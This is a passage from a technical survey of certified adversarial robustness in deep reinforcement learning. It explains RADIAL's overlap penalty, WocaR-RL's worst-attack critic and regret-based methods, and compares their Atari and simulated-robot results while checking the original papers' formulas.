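RADIAL-PPO bounds the training loss because a network that controls motors has no separate output for each possible command. In a video game with a few buttons, the network has a separate output for each action, and a relaxation can bound each output. For this case, Oikarinen and colleagues propose a second design, which compares the bounds of different actions.

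### The overlap penalty

Let $a$ be the action the agent took in state $s$, and $y$ any other action. The adversarial loss for DQN is

$$L_{\text{adv}}=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{y\ne a}G(s,y)\,\max\big(0,\ \overline Q(s,y,\varepsilon)-\underline Q(s,a,\varepsilon)+\tfrac12G(s,y)\big)\Big],$$

$$G(s,y)=\max\big(0,\ Q(s,a)-Q(s,y)\big).$$

The value gap $G$ is how much worse $y$ is than $a$ on the unperturbed observation. The difference $\overline Q(s,y,\varepsilon)-\underline Q(s,a,\varepsilon)$ is positive when the top of the worse action's interval is above the bottom of the better action's interval. The loss adds half the gap as a margin, so the penalty disappears only when the intervals are at least $G/2$ apart. As in RADIAL-PPO, training combines this loss with the nominal loss, which has a weight of 0.8 in the DQN experiments.

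If the lower bound of $a$ lies a distance $d$ below $Q(s,a)$ and the upper bound of $y$ lies a distance $u$ above $Q(s,y)$, the second factor equals $\max(0,\ d+u-\tfrac12G)$. Training therefore pushes the sum of the two distances down to half the gap or less.

In the two-action network from the IBP illustration, going left at $x=1$ is worth 1 and going right 0.5, so the gap is 0.5. For $\varepsilon=0.2$, IBP gives [0.2, 1.8] for left and [0.3, 0.7] for right. The overlap is $0.7-0.2=0.5$ and the margin is 0.25, so the penalty is the gap times their sum, $0.5\cdot(0.5+0.25)=0.375$. No permitted perturbation changes the action, so the penalty comes entirely from the margin and the looseness of IBP. With CROWN's exact bounds, the second factor would be $\max(0,\ 0.7-1+0.25)=0$. The IBP penalty is positive for every budget above 0.05, although IBP can prove the action safe for budgets up to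 0.1.

The weight $G$ makes the penalty depend on how much worse a changed action would be. With the interval widths from the example, the penalty is 0.095 for a gap of 0.1, 0.5 for a gap of 1, and 0 for a gap of 2 or more. It is low for actions that are almost as good, because switching to them does little harm, and zero for actions so much worse that the perturbation cannot make the agent choose them. However, like the advantages in RADIAL-PPO, the gap does not account for the damage that later perturbations could do.

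If the penalty is zero in a state where the agent took its preferred action, an adversary can at most make it switch to an action it values equally. A zero penalty therefore certifies the network's output in that state, but it does not bound the DQN loss, which may be large even when all the intervals are well separated.

A margin proportional to the gap also avoids the distortion that SA-DQN's fixed margin can cause when two actions have nearly equal values. Oikarinen and colleagues compared predicted Q-values with the discounted reward that followed, over one episode of Freeway. SA-DQN consistently overestimated this reward, and its errors were larger than RADIAL's.

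For A3C, the same design uses bounds on the policy's outputs instead of Q-values.

### Why the design needs discrete actions

A robot's motor can receive any command in a range, so the sum over other actions would become an integral. Leaving out the single action $a$ doesn't change an integral, so $a$ would be compared with itself, and its interval always overlaps itself. The integral would also usually have to be estimated from random samples of actions.

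A weight like $G$ would cancel the self-comparison, but without a separate output for each command there would still be no bounds to compare. Oikarinen and colleagues considered comparing upper and lower bounds on each command's probability instead. They judged a loss designed for continuous control to be better, because that probability depends only on the command's distance from the mean.

### A strict bound on the DQN loss

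RADIAL's first design, the strict upper bound on the standard loss, also has a DQN version. Let $B$ be DQN's regression target. The adversarial loss is

$$L_{\text{adv}}=\mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{q\in\{\underline Q(s,a),\,\overline Q(s,a)\}}(B-q)^2+\sum_{y\ne a}\ \max_{q\in\{\underline Q(s,y),\,\overline Q(s,y)\}}\big(Q(s,y)-q\big)^2\Big].$$

The first term is an upper bound on the ordinary DQN loss. A squared error is largest at one end of an interval, so checking both ends is enough to find the bound. The ordinary loss covers only the action the agent took, and bounding it alone would not limit how far a perturbation could raise the values of other actions. The second term therefore penalises wide intervals for those actions too. At $\varepsilon=0$, the second term vanishes and the first becomes the ordinary loss.

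In the example, with a target of 1 for going left, the first term is 0.64, as before, and the second is $0.2^2=0.04$, which gives 0.68. Suppose going right were worth 10 less, with an interval just as wide. No perturbation of this size could then make the agent go right, and the overlap penalty would fall from 0.375 to 0, but the strict bound would still be 0.68.

### The strict bound did worse

Oikarinen and colleagues tested both designs on four Atari games. They trained every robust agent for a budget of 1/255 and attacked it with PGD at up to five times that budget. Each cell gives the nominal score, then the scores at 1/255, 3/255 and 5/255, averaged over 20 runs.

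| Agent | BankHeist | Freeway | Pong | RoadRunner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DQN | 1,325.5 / 29.5 / 0 / 0 | 33.9 / 0 / 0 / 0 | 21 / −21 / −21 / −20.9 | 43,390 / 0 / 0 / 0 |
| SA-DQN | 1,237.6 / 1,237 / 1,213 / 1,130 | 30 / 30 / 30.1 / 27.7 | 21 / 21 / 21 / −19.8 | 45,870 / 44,300 / 20,170 / 3,350 |
| RADIAL, strict bound | 1,318.5 / 1,268.5 / 1,258 / 1,063.5 | 21.8 / 21.8 / 21.8 / 21.8 | 9.9 / 13.7 / 13.3 / 1.1 | 40,815 / 4,240 / 0 / 0 |
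| RADIAL, overlap penalty | 1,349.5 / 1,349.5 / 1,348 / 1,182.5 | 33.2 / 33.4 / 33.4 / 29.1 | 21 / 21 / 21 / 21 | 44,495 / 44,445 / 39,560 / 23,820 |

Agents trained with the overlap penalty scored higher than those trained with the strict bound on every game and at every perturbation budget. On RoadRunner at a budget of 1/255, the scores were 44,445 with the overlap penalty and 4,240 with the strict bound. On Pong, they were 21 and 13.7.

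The strict bound failed in two opposite ways. On Freeway, the relaxation certified all of the agent's actions, but the score was a third lower than ordinary DQN's and did not change under any attack. An agent that walked straight ahead regardless of the traffic might produce this result. On RoadRunner, the agent played almost as well as ordinary DQN without an attack but worse under attack, and the relaxation could not certify any of its actions.

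Oikarinen and colleagues give no reason for the gap between the designs, so any explanation is conjecture. The most obvious one is that DQN's loss measures how accurate the Q-values are, whereas the agent acts only on their order. Training on the strict bound pushes every interval to be narrow, including those of actions that no perturbation could make the agent choose. This favours a network that reacts little to its input, which would fit the results on Freeway and perhaps Pong.

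The strict bound can also distort the Q-values. Suppose the target for an action is 10 one time in ten and 0 otherwise. The nominal loss is lowest when the Q-value is 1, the average target. If the bounds lie 1 above and 1 below the Q-value, the strict bound is lowest when the Q-value is 0.2, because adding the same width to every error before squaring gives the many small errors more influence. With a mixture of 80 per cent nominal loss and 20 per cent strict bound, the minimum is at 0.84. This error would enter the targets of earlier states, as it does with SA-DQN's margin.

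Neither effect explains the result on RoadRunner, where training seems to have constrained the network too little. The two adversarial losses have different scales, so a weight of 0.2 may have worked for the overlap penalty but been too small for the strict bound.

*Towards Optimal Adversarial Robust Reinforcement Learning with Infinity Measurement Error* (2025) argues on theoretical grounds that a robust agent needs Q-values whose largest error over all states is small. DQN minimises an average of squared errors, which can be low even if a few states have large errors, and an adversary can exploit those states. This separate weakness may limit what any bound on DQN's loss can achieve. It does not explain why the overlap penalty did better, since that penalty is also an average over states.

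The A3C results are some evidence that the squared loss is part of the problem. A3C's policy loss weights an action's log-probability by its advantage, so its strict bound uses the same worst-case probabilities as PPO's. The bound computes the value error and the term that encourages exploration without perturbation.

| Agent | BankHeist | Pong | RoadRunner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary A3C | 1,109 / 1,102.5 / 534.5 / 115 | 21 / 21 / 21 / −17.9 | 34,420 / 31,040 / 3,025 / 350 |
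| RADIAL, strict bound | 760 / 704.5 / 517 / 313.5 | 20.8 / 20.9 / 20.8 / 20.8 | 32,545 / 30,930 / 28,690 / 29,485 |
| RADIAL, overlap penalty | 1,036.5 / 975 / 949 / 712 | 21 / 21 / 21 / 21 | 34,825 / 31,960 / 29,920 / 31,545 |

On Pong and RoadRunner, agents trained with the strict bound scored within 7 per cent of those trained with the overlap penalty at every budget, but on BankHeist they scored far lower. This was an easier test than the DQN one, because ordinary A3C agents already withstood PGD at 1/255. On BankHeist, the ordinary agent outscored both robust ones at that budget, and the benefit of training with bounds appeared only at 3/255 and above.

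### Scores and training time against SA-DQN

At a perturbation budget of 1/255, which both methods used in training, RADIAL with the overlap penalty scored 9 per cent higher than SA-DQN on BankHeist and 11 per cent higher on Freeway. The two were level on Pong and RoadRunner, but RADIAL did better on both at larger budgets. Its RoadRunner score at 3/255 was about twice SA-DQN's, and at 5/255 it still won every point in Pong, while SA-DQN lost almost all of them. RADIAL's lead on BankHeist at 5/255, 1,182.5 to 1,130, is about as large as the spread between runs.

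Neither method trained with bounds for budgets above 1/255, so these wider margins are experimental results, measured only under PGD attacks.

The share of certified actions predicts these scores poorly. On Pong, SA-DQN had the higher share, but RADIAL withstood the largest attack and SA-DQN did not. On RoadRunner, RADIAL had the higher share, at 99.4 per cent compared with 60.2 per cent for SA-DQN.

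RADIAL took the ordinary DQN agents released with SA-DQN, which had already trained for 6 million steps, and trained them for another 4.5 million. The perturbation budget rose from 0 to 1/255 over the first 4 million additional steps. SA-DQN's agents trained for 6 million frames in total, so longer training may explain part of RADIAL's lead.

RADIAL-DQN nevertheless trained faster than SA-DQN. Oikarinen and colleagues report 17 hours and 35 hours respectively on the same hardware. As with PPO, most of the speedup probably comes from using IBP. The A3C agents took about 4 hours, with or without robust training, on a larger machine with four graphics cards.

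### How much the relaxation and the margin matter

To test whether using IBP's less computationally demanding bounds lowered scores, Oikarinen and colleagues also trained RADIAL with CROWN-IBP. Pong scores were perfect with both methods. On Freeway, CROWN-IBP raised the nominal score from 33.2 to 34.0 but lowered the score at 5/255 from 29.1 to 25.8. On RoadRunner, it did worse throughout, lowering the nominal score from 44,495 to 35,240 and the score at 5/255 from 23,820 to 18,315. BankHeist scores at 1/255 were almost the same, 1,337.5 with CROWN-IBP and 1,349.5 with IBP.

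Tighter bounds therefore brought no consistent benefit, as has also been found in image classification. Four games are too few to show that IBP is better, but the results suggest that RADIAL can work with loose bounds.

SA-DQN apparently cannot be trained reliably with IBP. It still scored 21 on Pong under an attack of size 1/255, but it scored 0 on BankHeist even without an attack. This fits the suspicion that a fixed margin does the most harm when the bounds are loose.

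The size of RADIAL's margin matters more than the choice of relaxation. The margin is a fraction $c$ of the gap, and Oikarinen and colleagues chose $c=0.5$ for simplicity, without tuning it. Agents trained with $c=0$ did not become robust enough, and with $c=1$ the penalty would disappear only if the intervals had zero width.

| Loss | BankHeist | RoadRunner |
|---|---|---|
| c = 0.25 | 1,347.5 / 1,214.5 / 1,257 / 1,113.5 | 20,385 / 15,135 / 10,795 / 11,220 |
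| c = 0.5 | 1,349.5 / 1,349.5 / 1,348 / 1,182.5 | 44,495 / 44,445 / 39,560 / 23,820 |
| c = 0.75 | 896 / 896 / 896 / 896 | 4,870 / 4,870 / 4,870 / 4,870 |
| Symmetric, c = 0.5 | 1,325 / 1,325 / 1,325 / 1,305 | 34,905 / 35,315 / 33,315 / 21,385 |

At $c=0.75$, no attack changed the scores, but they were low. Oikarinen and colleagues think the requirement was so strict that the agent fell back on a simple policy. On RoadRunner, the nominal score at $c=0.25$ was less than half of that at $c=0.5$, which is harder to explain because a weaker requirement should leave the agent freer to play well. Chance differences between training runs may be responsible, in which case they could also affect other RoadRunner comparisons.

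The last row tests a symmetric version of the penalty, which adds the corresponding penalty for actions better than $a$. DQN agents sometimes explore by taking random actions. If $a$ is the worst action available, every $G$ in the original penalty is zero and the agent learns nothing about robustness from that step. The symmetric version raised the BankHeist score at 5/255 from 1,182.5 to 1,305, but lowered most other scores. Oikarinen and colleagues suggest that stricter separation may make it harder for the network to correct a wrong ranking it has learned.

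### Later uses of the gap between Q-values

RADIAL treats the gap between two actions' values as fixed and narrows the intervals around them. *CAMP in the Odyssey* (2025) instead uses a loss that widens the gap between the best and second-best Q-values. It certifies robustness by adding random noise to the observations, and a wider gap lets the certificates cover larger perturbations. Widening the gap could reinforce a wrong ranking, so CAMP uses a second network to check whether the top-ranked action yields a higher return than the second.

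*DRL-Based Robust Multi-Timescale Anti-Jamming Approaches under State Uncertainty* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes an application closer to RADIAL. An agent learns to keep a radio link working while three jammers interfere with it. Separate networks choose the channel, the transmission power and the modulation (how the signal encodes data). The agent's measurement of each jammer's power can be off by up to 10 watts.

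NQC-DDQN computes IBP bounds on the Q-values. An action is "misleading" if its upper bound lies above the lower bound of the action with the highest Q-value under the true reading, and the method adds each such overlap to the loss. Unlike RADIAL, it has no margin and does not weight the overlap by the value gap. In the two-action example, its penalty would be 0.5, and would stay 0.5 if both actions were equally good and their intervals overlapped by the same amount. A function at the output also pulls each Q-value towards the centre of its interval.

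With perfect measurements, NQC-DDQN transmitted 2.4 per cent less data than an ordinary agent, and a rival version trained on PGD attacks transmitted 3.1 per cent less. Zhao and colleagues then added measurement errors and counted how often each agent made the choice that the ordinary agent would make with perfect measurements. NQC-DDQN still made that choice about 83 per cent of the time for errors up to 10 watts, the limit it had trained for. The ordinary agent's share fell as the errors grew, reaching 42 per cent at 20 watts.

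These tests used random errors, with 200 runs per level, so they show resistance to noise but do not measure the worst case. Zhao and colleagues say the method guarantees that the action stays the same while the error is within the permitted limit, but their formulas do not support this. Their rule for a linear layer computes the lower limit of the output from the lower limits of all inputs, even those with negative weights. For the difference $x_1-x_2$ of two inputs between 0 and 1, it gives an interval from 0 to 0, but the true range is −1 to 1. The code may use the correct rule, but bounds computed with the printed formulas could miss harmful errors.

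The function that compresses the Q-values can also make an interval's limits invalid. It multiplies a value's distance from the centre by $e^{-0.005\,|\text{distance}|}$, so the compressed distance grows until the original distance reaches 200 and then shrinks. If an interval extends 400 to either side, its ends move to 54 from the centre, but values that were 200 away move to 74, outside the new limits. Rewards in the modulation network reach several hundred, so intervals this wide are possible. Each network has only three layers of 32 units, so an exact solver could probably check whether the chosen action ever changes.

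## Bounding long-run value with a second critic: WocaR-RL

RADIAL penalises a possible change of action more heavily when the new action is worse, but it takes the values of both actions from play without an attack. WocaR-RL, short for worst-case-aware robust reinforcement learning, adds a second critic, which Liang and colleagues train to estimate the reward that follows an action if an adversary then perturbs every observation as harmfully as the budget allows. The agent learns to prefer actions that do well on both this estimate and the usual one.

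### The worst-attack Bellman operator

DQN's regression target uses the best action in the next state, because the agent will be free to choose it. Under attack, the adversary in effect makes the choice, but only among the actions it can provoke. For a deterministic policy $\pi$, these form the possible-action set

$$\mathcal A_{\text{adv}}(s)=\{a:\ \pi(\hat s)=a\ \text{for some}\ \hat s\in B(s)\}.$$

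Liang and colleagues define the worst-attack Bellman operator, a rule that turns any estimate $Q$ of the action values into an updated one:

$$(\mathcal T Q)(s,a)=\mathbb E_{s'}\Big[R(s,a)+\gamma\min_{a'\in\mathcal A_{\text{adv}}(s')}Q(s',a')\Big].$$

In the earlier example, a car could take a main road for a return of 10 or a side road for 9, but on the side road an adversary could make it drive off a cliff. According to nominal values, being forced onto the side road reduces the return by 1. The operator assigns the side road a value of 0 because the possible-action set at the cliff contains the fatal turn, so the reduction becomes 10. If training later makes the steering at the cliff immune to perturbation, the set no longer contains the fatal turn and the side road's value returns to 9.

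The operator is a contraction, so it brings any two estimates closer together. Suppose two estimates differ by at most $d$ for every state and action. Their minimums over the same set of actions then also differ by at most $d$, and so do the averages of these minimums over next states. The update multiplies these averages by $\gamma$ and adds the same reward to both, so the updated estimates differ by at most $\gamma d$. Repeated updates therefore converge to the same fixed point from any initial estimate. For $\gamma=0.99$, the remaining error halves about every 69 updates.

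The strongest adversary always makes the agent take the worst action in the set, so the agent's action values under that adversary, $Q_{\text{wc}}$, are this fixed point. The value of a state under attack is $\underline V(s)=\min_{a\in\mathcal A_{\text{adv}}(s)}Q_{\text{wc}}(s,a)$. This is equivalent to the earlier recursion for $\underline V$, but it takes the minimum over actions instead of observations, which is a far smaller search in a game with only a few actions.

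### Why a relaxation gives a lower bound

The difficulty now is finding the possible-action set, which WocaR-RL approximates with a relaxation. For DQN, IBP gives upper and lower limits on each action's Q-value, and an action enters the set if its upper limit exceeds the lower limits of all other actions. For a robot, the set is the box between the lower and upper limits on each motor's mean command. Both sets contain every action the adversary can provoke and perhaps some that it cannot.

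Suppose an action earns no immediate reward and leads to a state with two actions, worth 1 and 0.5 under attack, and $\gamma=0.9$. If the adversary can provoke only the first action, the updated value is $0.9\cdot1=0.9$. If the relaxation also admits the second, the updated value is $0.9\cdot0.5=0.45$. In the two-action network from the IBP illustration, at $\varepsilon=0.2$, IBP admits both actions, while CROWN admits only the preferred one.

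Taking the minimum over a larger set can never give a higher value, so each update with the superset gives a value at or below the exact one. Lower values for the next state also never raise the result. The fixed point is therefore at or below $Q_{\text{wc}}$ for every state and action, so it is a lower bound on the value under attack. Using a learned attacker to estimate the worst-case value can instead give an estimate that is too high.

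The slack can accumulate over an episode. Suppose an agent earns 1 at each step for the right action and 0 for the wrong one, so its nominal value at $\gamma=0.9$ is 10. If the relaxation mistakenly admits the wrong action in every state, the lower bound is 0.

### The losses

Liang and colleagues represent $Q_{\text{wc}}$ with a neural network, the worst-attack critic, and train it to minimize the squared error from the updated values, as DQN does with its targets. The critic can learn from stored experience because the set of possible actions is computed by applying the relaxation to the current policy. ATLA, by contrast, needs separate interaction with the environment to train its attacker.

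The policy then learns to favour actions that the critic rates highly:

$$L_{\text{wst}}=-\frac1N\sum_{t=1}^N\sum_a\pi(a\mid s_t)\,Q_{\text{wc}}(s_t,a).$$

A third component limits how far perturbations can change the policy's output. It resembles SA-PPO's penalty, but each state has a weight:

$$L_{\text{reg}}=\frac1N\sum_{t=1}^N w(s_t)\max_{\hat s\in B(s_t)}\operatorname{Dist}\big(\pi(s_t),\pi(\hat s)\big),\qquad w(s)=\max_aQ(s,a)-\min_aQ(s,a).$$

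The weight is large where a bad action would greatly reduce the agent's return. In Pong, Liang and colleagues found high weights when the ball was close to the agent's paddle. The weighting addresses the objection that SA-PPO penalises a small change in steering equally in an empty field and on a narrow bridge.

This definition uses nominal values, so at the junction in the cliff example the weight would be only 1. The PPO version uses $V(s)-\min_aQ_{\text{wc}}(s,a)$ instead, because PPO has no network for nominal Q-values. That formula accounts for later attacks, so it gives a weight of 10.

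The full objective for the policy is

$$L=L_{\text{RL}}+\kappa_{\text{wst}}L_{\text{wst}}+\kappa_{\text{reg}}L_{\text{reg}},$$

where $L_{\text{RL}}$ is the ordinary loss. Lowering $L_{\text{reg}}$ also helps the critic, because a more stable policy has a smaller possible-action set.

In WocaR-PPO, the second term is a bonus $\kappa_{\text{wst}}Q_{\text{wc}}$ added to each advantage inside the clipped loss. WocaR-DQN trains three networks: an ordinary Q-network, the worst-attack critic and a "robust" Q-network that chooses the actions. In the published formula for the robust network's target, the ordinary network's value is multiplied by $\kappa_{\text{wst}}$ and the worst-attack critic's value by $1-\kappa_{\text{wst}}$. The training schedule keeps $\kappa_{\text{wst}}$ at 0 for the first 2 million steps and then raises it to 0.5, so under this formula the robust network would start by learning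 only from worst-case values. The two weights are probably swapped in print, since Liang and colleagues describe gradually increasing the weight on the worst case.

### Where the guarantee is lost

The lower bound holds for the exact fixed point, but the agent trains with a network that only approximates it. If the critic's output differed from its own target by at most $\delta$ for every state and action, the contraction would limit its total error to $\delta/(1-\gamma)$, or $100\delta$ at $\gamma=0.99$. Subtracting that amount would restore the lower bound. However, the critic's loss, like DQN's, measures average error, and a low average does not limit the largest error.

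*Towards Optimal Adversarial Robust Q-learning with Bellman Infinity-error* (2024) proves how wide this gap can be for ordinary Q-values. The proof changes the optimal Q-values only within a short interval of states. As the interval shrinks, the average mismatch between the Q-values and their targets approaches zero, but the largest error in the Q-values does not shrink. For example, an error of 10 in one state out of 10,000 adds only 0.01 to the mean squared error.

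The proposed remedy is to minimise the largest mismatch, called the Bellman infinity-error. *Towards Optimal Adversarial Robust Reinforcement Learning with Infinity Measurement Error* extends the argument to methods that train a policy directly. It illustrates the benefit with an example in which the Q-values differ from the optimal ones by at most $\delta$ everywhere. The states where a perturbation can cause a wrong action then cover a range of only about $2\varepsilon$, plus a term that shrinks with $\delta$. The same reasoning should apply to WocaR's critic, whose operator is also a contraction in the largest error.

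Continuous actions introduce a second gap. The critic is a curved function of the motor commands, so Liang and colleagues search for its minimum over the box with 50 steps of gradient descent. The search can stop above the true minimum, which makes the target too high. They report that the search converges to a good solution and takes 18 per cent of training time.

It is also unclear how they computed the box for the robots. Their algorithm uses IBP, and they describe a tighter relaxation built on it in their implementation notes, but in their experimental settings they list PGD as the method for computing the bounds on the policy network. PGD may miss the most harmful actions, so the resulting set could be too small, and then even an exact critic would not give a lower bound.

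Liang and colleagues compared the critic's estimates during training with the agent's return under PA-AD, the strongest learned attacker available at the time. The estimates and returns rose and fell together on Walker2d and Ant. Because training rescales the rewards, the two are on different scales, so the comparison cannot show whether the estimates lie below the true worst-case return.

### Results on simulated robots

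The evidence for robustness therefore comes from attacking the trained agents. Liang and colleagues used the same robots and budgets as the ATLA experiments and trained 100 attackers of each learned type against every agent. For each method, they trained 30 agents and reported one with middling performance. The table gives the nominal return and then the lowest return under any of five attacks.

| Training method | Hopper | Walker2d | HalfCheetah | Ant |
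|---|---|---|---|---|
| SA-PPO | 3,705 / 856 | 4,487 / 1,042 | 3,632 / 2,512 | 4,292 / −1,296 |
| RADIAL-PPO | 3,740 / 1,439 | 5,251 / 1,395 | 4,724 / 2,674 | 5,076 / 1,544 |
| ATLA | 3,291 / 1,232 | 3,842 / 1,224 | 6,157 / 2,576 | 5,359 / 220 |
| PA-ATLA | 3,449 / 1,529 | 4,178 / 2,248 | 6,289 / 3,840 | 5,469 / 2,986 |
| WocaR-PPO | 3,616 / 2,390 | 4,156 / 2,722 | 6,032 / 4,269 | 5,596 / 3,164 |

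WocaR-PPO had the highest return under attack on every robot. Its lead over PA-ATLA, the best method based on a learned attacker, was 56 per cent on Hopper, about 20 per cent on Walker2d and 11 per cent on HalfCheetah. On Ant it was 6 per cent, which is small compared with the spread between episodes.

WocaR-PPO also trained faster. On the three smaller robots it used 2 million steps, while PA-ATLA used 5 million, and on Hopper it took 2.3 hours, compared with 5.2 for PA-ATLA. On Ant it used 7.5 million steps and took 8.7 hours, while PA-ATLA used 10 million steps and took 12.3 hours. SA-PPO took 3.0 hours on Hopper and 8.9 on Ant.

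When Liang and colleagues limited all methods to WocaR-PPO's number of steps, PA-ATLA's lowest return on Ant fell to 1,765. This figure may understate PA-ATLA's performance, since Sun and colleagues had reported 2,403 under PA-AD after only 5 million steps.

WocaR-PPO trains without an attacker, so it has no particular opponent to adapt to, and the Hopper results fit this. PA-ATLA earned 2,521 under PA-AD, the attacker it trained against, but 1,529 under ATLA's attacker. WocaR-PPO earned 2,579 under PA-AD and 2,390 under ATLA's attacker. On Walker2d, Liang and colleagues observed that the PA-ATLA agent hopped on one leg, while the WocaR-PPO agent lowered its body, which they consider a more natural way to keep steady.

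The comparison with SA-PPO may be uneven, because Liang and colleagues say that WocaR-PPO uses an LSTM, a network with memory, while the SA-PPO scores match those of an agent without one. Memory had clearly helped ATLA, but it does not explain WocaR-PPO's lead over ATLA and PA-ATLA, which also used LSTMs.

### Results on Atari

Liang and colleagues compared WocaR-DQN with SA-DQN and RADIAL on Atari games under three attacks: PGD with 10 steps, MinBest (a single gradient step that makes the agent's preferred action less likely), and PA-AD. Each cell lists the nominal score, then the scores under PGD, MinBest and PA-AD at a budget of 3/255.

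| Agent | Pong | Freeway | BankHeist | RoadRunner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DQN | 21 / −21 / −9.7 / −19 | 34 / 0 / 5.5 / 4.7 | 1,308 / 0 / 119 / 102 | 45,527 / 0 / 2,985 / 203 |
| SA-DQN | 21 / 21 / 20.6 / 18.7 | 30 / 30 / 18.3 / 9.5 | 1,245 / 1,176 / 1,024 / 489 | 44,638 / 20,678 / 4,214 / 5,516 |
| RADIAL | 21 / 21 / 19.5 / 13.2 | 33.1 / 33.2 / 16.4 / 10.8 | 1,178 / 1,176 / 928 / 508 | 44,675 / 38,576 / 8,476 / 1,290 |
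| WocaR-DQN | 21 / 21 / 20.8 / 19.7 | 31.2 / 31.4 / 19.8 / 12.3 | 1,220 / 1,214 / 1,045 / 754 | 44,156 / 38,720 / 10,545 / 8,239 |

WocaR-DQN and RADIAL did about equally well under PGD. Under PA-AD, which plans ahead, WocaR-DQN scored 48 per cent more than RADIAL on BankHeist and more than six times as much on RoadRunner, where it also beat SA-DQN by 49 per cent. It still lost more than 80 per cent of its score on RoadRunner and 60 per cent on Freeway. With perturbations limited to 1/255, its leads under PA-AD were much smaller, except on Freeway.

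Liang and colleagues trained the RADIAL agents in their comparison themselves, and those agents had a nominal score of 1,178 on BankHeist. Oikarinen and colleagues, who introduced RADIAL, report a nominal score of 1,349.5, and 1,348 under PGD at 3/255. With those figures, RADIAL would beat WocaR-DQN, which scores 1,214 under PGD. It is unknown how the original RADIAL agent would do under PA-AD.

The results for SA-DQN on Freeway also conflict. Zhang and colleagues certified all of the agent's actions at 1/255, so no attack of that size should lower its score. Liang and colleagues report that PA-AD at 1/255 reduced the agent's score from 30.0 to 20.1. Either their retrained agent lacked the certificates, or the attack exceeded its stated budget. If the attack was too large, the scores at 3/255 are affected too.

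WocaR-DQN took about 18 hours to train, one hour more than RADIAL and about half as long as SA-DQN. Liang and colleagues did not train PA-ATLA with DQN, but they compared it with WocaR on BankHeist using A2C, an algorithm similar to A3C. Under the PA-AD attack at 3/255, WocaR's agent scored 879 and PA-ATLA's scored 757. Their scores without an attack were nearly equal.

### Which component matters

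Removing the state weight $w(s)$ made WocaR-PPO less robust on all four robots, and adding it to SA-PPO made that method more robust. Removing $L_{\text{reg}}$ altogether also made WocaR-PPO less robust, but on Hopper it still did better than ATLA and PA-ATLA. Liang and colleagues conclude that the worst-attack critic contributes most of the improvement over training with attackers.

Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2026), in *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning*, offer a theoretical reason for combining the critic with a penalty on changes in the policy. Let $J$ be the nominal discounted return, $\underline J$ the worst-case return and $A_{\text{wc}}=Q_{\text{wc}}-\underline V$ the advantage under attack. They prove that

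$$J-\underline J\ \le\ -\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb E\big[A_{\text{wc}}\big]+\frac{4\max|R|}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,\mathbb E\big[D_{\text{TV}}\big],$$

with both averages taken over unperturbed play. The first term corresponds to WocaR's policy loss and the second to the penalty in SA-PPO.

The WocaR term adds no information to the inequality. By the reversed identity from the discussion of RADIAL, $\mathbb E[A_{\text{wc}}]/(1-\gamma)$ equals the gap $J-\underline J$, so moving it to the left and halving both sides leaves a bound that contains only the SA-PPO term. Lowering the WocaR term alone would widen the gap. The support for combining the two losses therefore comes from the experiments.

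Andam and colleagues also correct the constant in Zhang and colleagues' theorem from 19,802 to 20,000 times the largest reward at $\gamma=0.99$. They replace the fixed weight on the robustness loss with one that the algorithm adjusts during training. The weight rises while the estimated worst-case return is below a set threshold and falls once the return reaches it.

### Too much caution, and regret as an alternative

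Belaire and colleagues object that maximising the lowest possible value, as CARRL and WocaR-RL do, can make an agent too cautious to be useful. A loose relaxation makes this worse because the agent then gives up reward to avoid attacks that no adversary could carry out.

The objection applies more to a pure worst-case objective than to WocaR-RL, which adds a weighted worst-case value to the nominal one. In the earlier bridge example, the bridge was worth 10 without an attack and 0 under attack, while the side road was worth 5 either way. An agent that maximised only the worst case would take the side road. WocaR-PPO gives the worst-case value a weight of $\kappa_{\text{wst}}=0.8$ on the three smaller robots. With that weight, the bridge scores $10+0.8\cdot0=10$ and the side road $5+0.8\cdot5=9$, so the agent crosses the bridge.

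Judging by their nominal scores, the agents also seem only moderately cautious. WocaR-PPO earned 15 per cent less than ordinary PPO on HalfCheetah and 7 per cent less on Walker2d, but 14 per cent more on Hopper. WocaR-DQN's largest nominal loss was 8 per cent, on Freeway. Liang and colleagues trained agents with 40 values of $\kappa_{\text{wst}}$ and found that higher values raised the return under attack and lowered the nominal return.

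Belaire and colleagues propose minimising regret, the difference between the agent's value without an attack and its value under attack. The largest regret over all adversaries cannot be computed step by step as a value can, so they use an approximation called cumulative contradictory expected regret (CCER):

$$\delta(z)=R(z,\pi(z))-\min_{s\in B(z)}R(s,\pi(z))+\gamma\,\mathbb E\big[\delta(z')\big].$$

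For an observation $z$, the first two terms compare the reward of the chosen action if $z$ is correct with the lowest reward it would earn in any state the adversary could have disguised as $z$. The remaining terms of the sum follow unperturbed play. An agent that minimises this sum might keep a wide distance from other cars, where a small error in a distance reading makes little difference.

CCER counts only differences in immediate reward. If a wrong action reduces reward only many steps later, the difference may be zero when the action is taken, so CCER does not bound the true regret. Low regret also doesn't imply a high return, since an agent that does badly with or without an attack has low regret.

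They tested three versions. RAD-DRN learns CCER the way DQN learns Q-values, then trains another network to choose between the action with the highest value and the one with the lowest regret. RAD-PPO adapts PPO, and RAD-CHT trains against a sequence of increasingly capable adversaries. The table gives scores for a simulated highway and the four Atari games without an attack, under a learned attacker and under PGD.

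| Agent | Highway | Pong | Freeway | BankHeist | RoadRunner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RADIAL | 28.6 / 2.4 / 15.0 | 21 / 11 / 21 | 33.2 / 29.0 / 24.0 | 1,349 / 997 / 1,130 | 44,501 / 23,119 / 24,300 |
| WocaR | 21.5 / 6.2 / 6.2 | 21 / 18.7 / 20 | 31.2 / 19.8 / 28.1 | 1,220 / 1,207 / 1,154 | 44,156 / 25,570 / 12,750 |
| RAD-DRN | 24.9 / 22.7 / 18.8 | 21 / 14 / 14 | 33.2 / 30.0 / 27.7 | 1,340 / 1,170 / 1,211 | 42,900 / 29,090 / 27,150 |
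| RAD-PPO | 21.0 / 20.6 / 20.0 | 21 / 20.1 / 20.8 | 33.0 / 30.0 / 29.0 | 1,340 / 1,301 / 1,335 | 42,805 / 33,960 / 33,990 |

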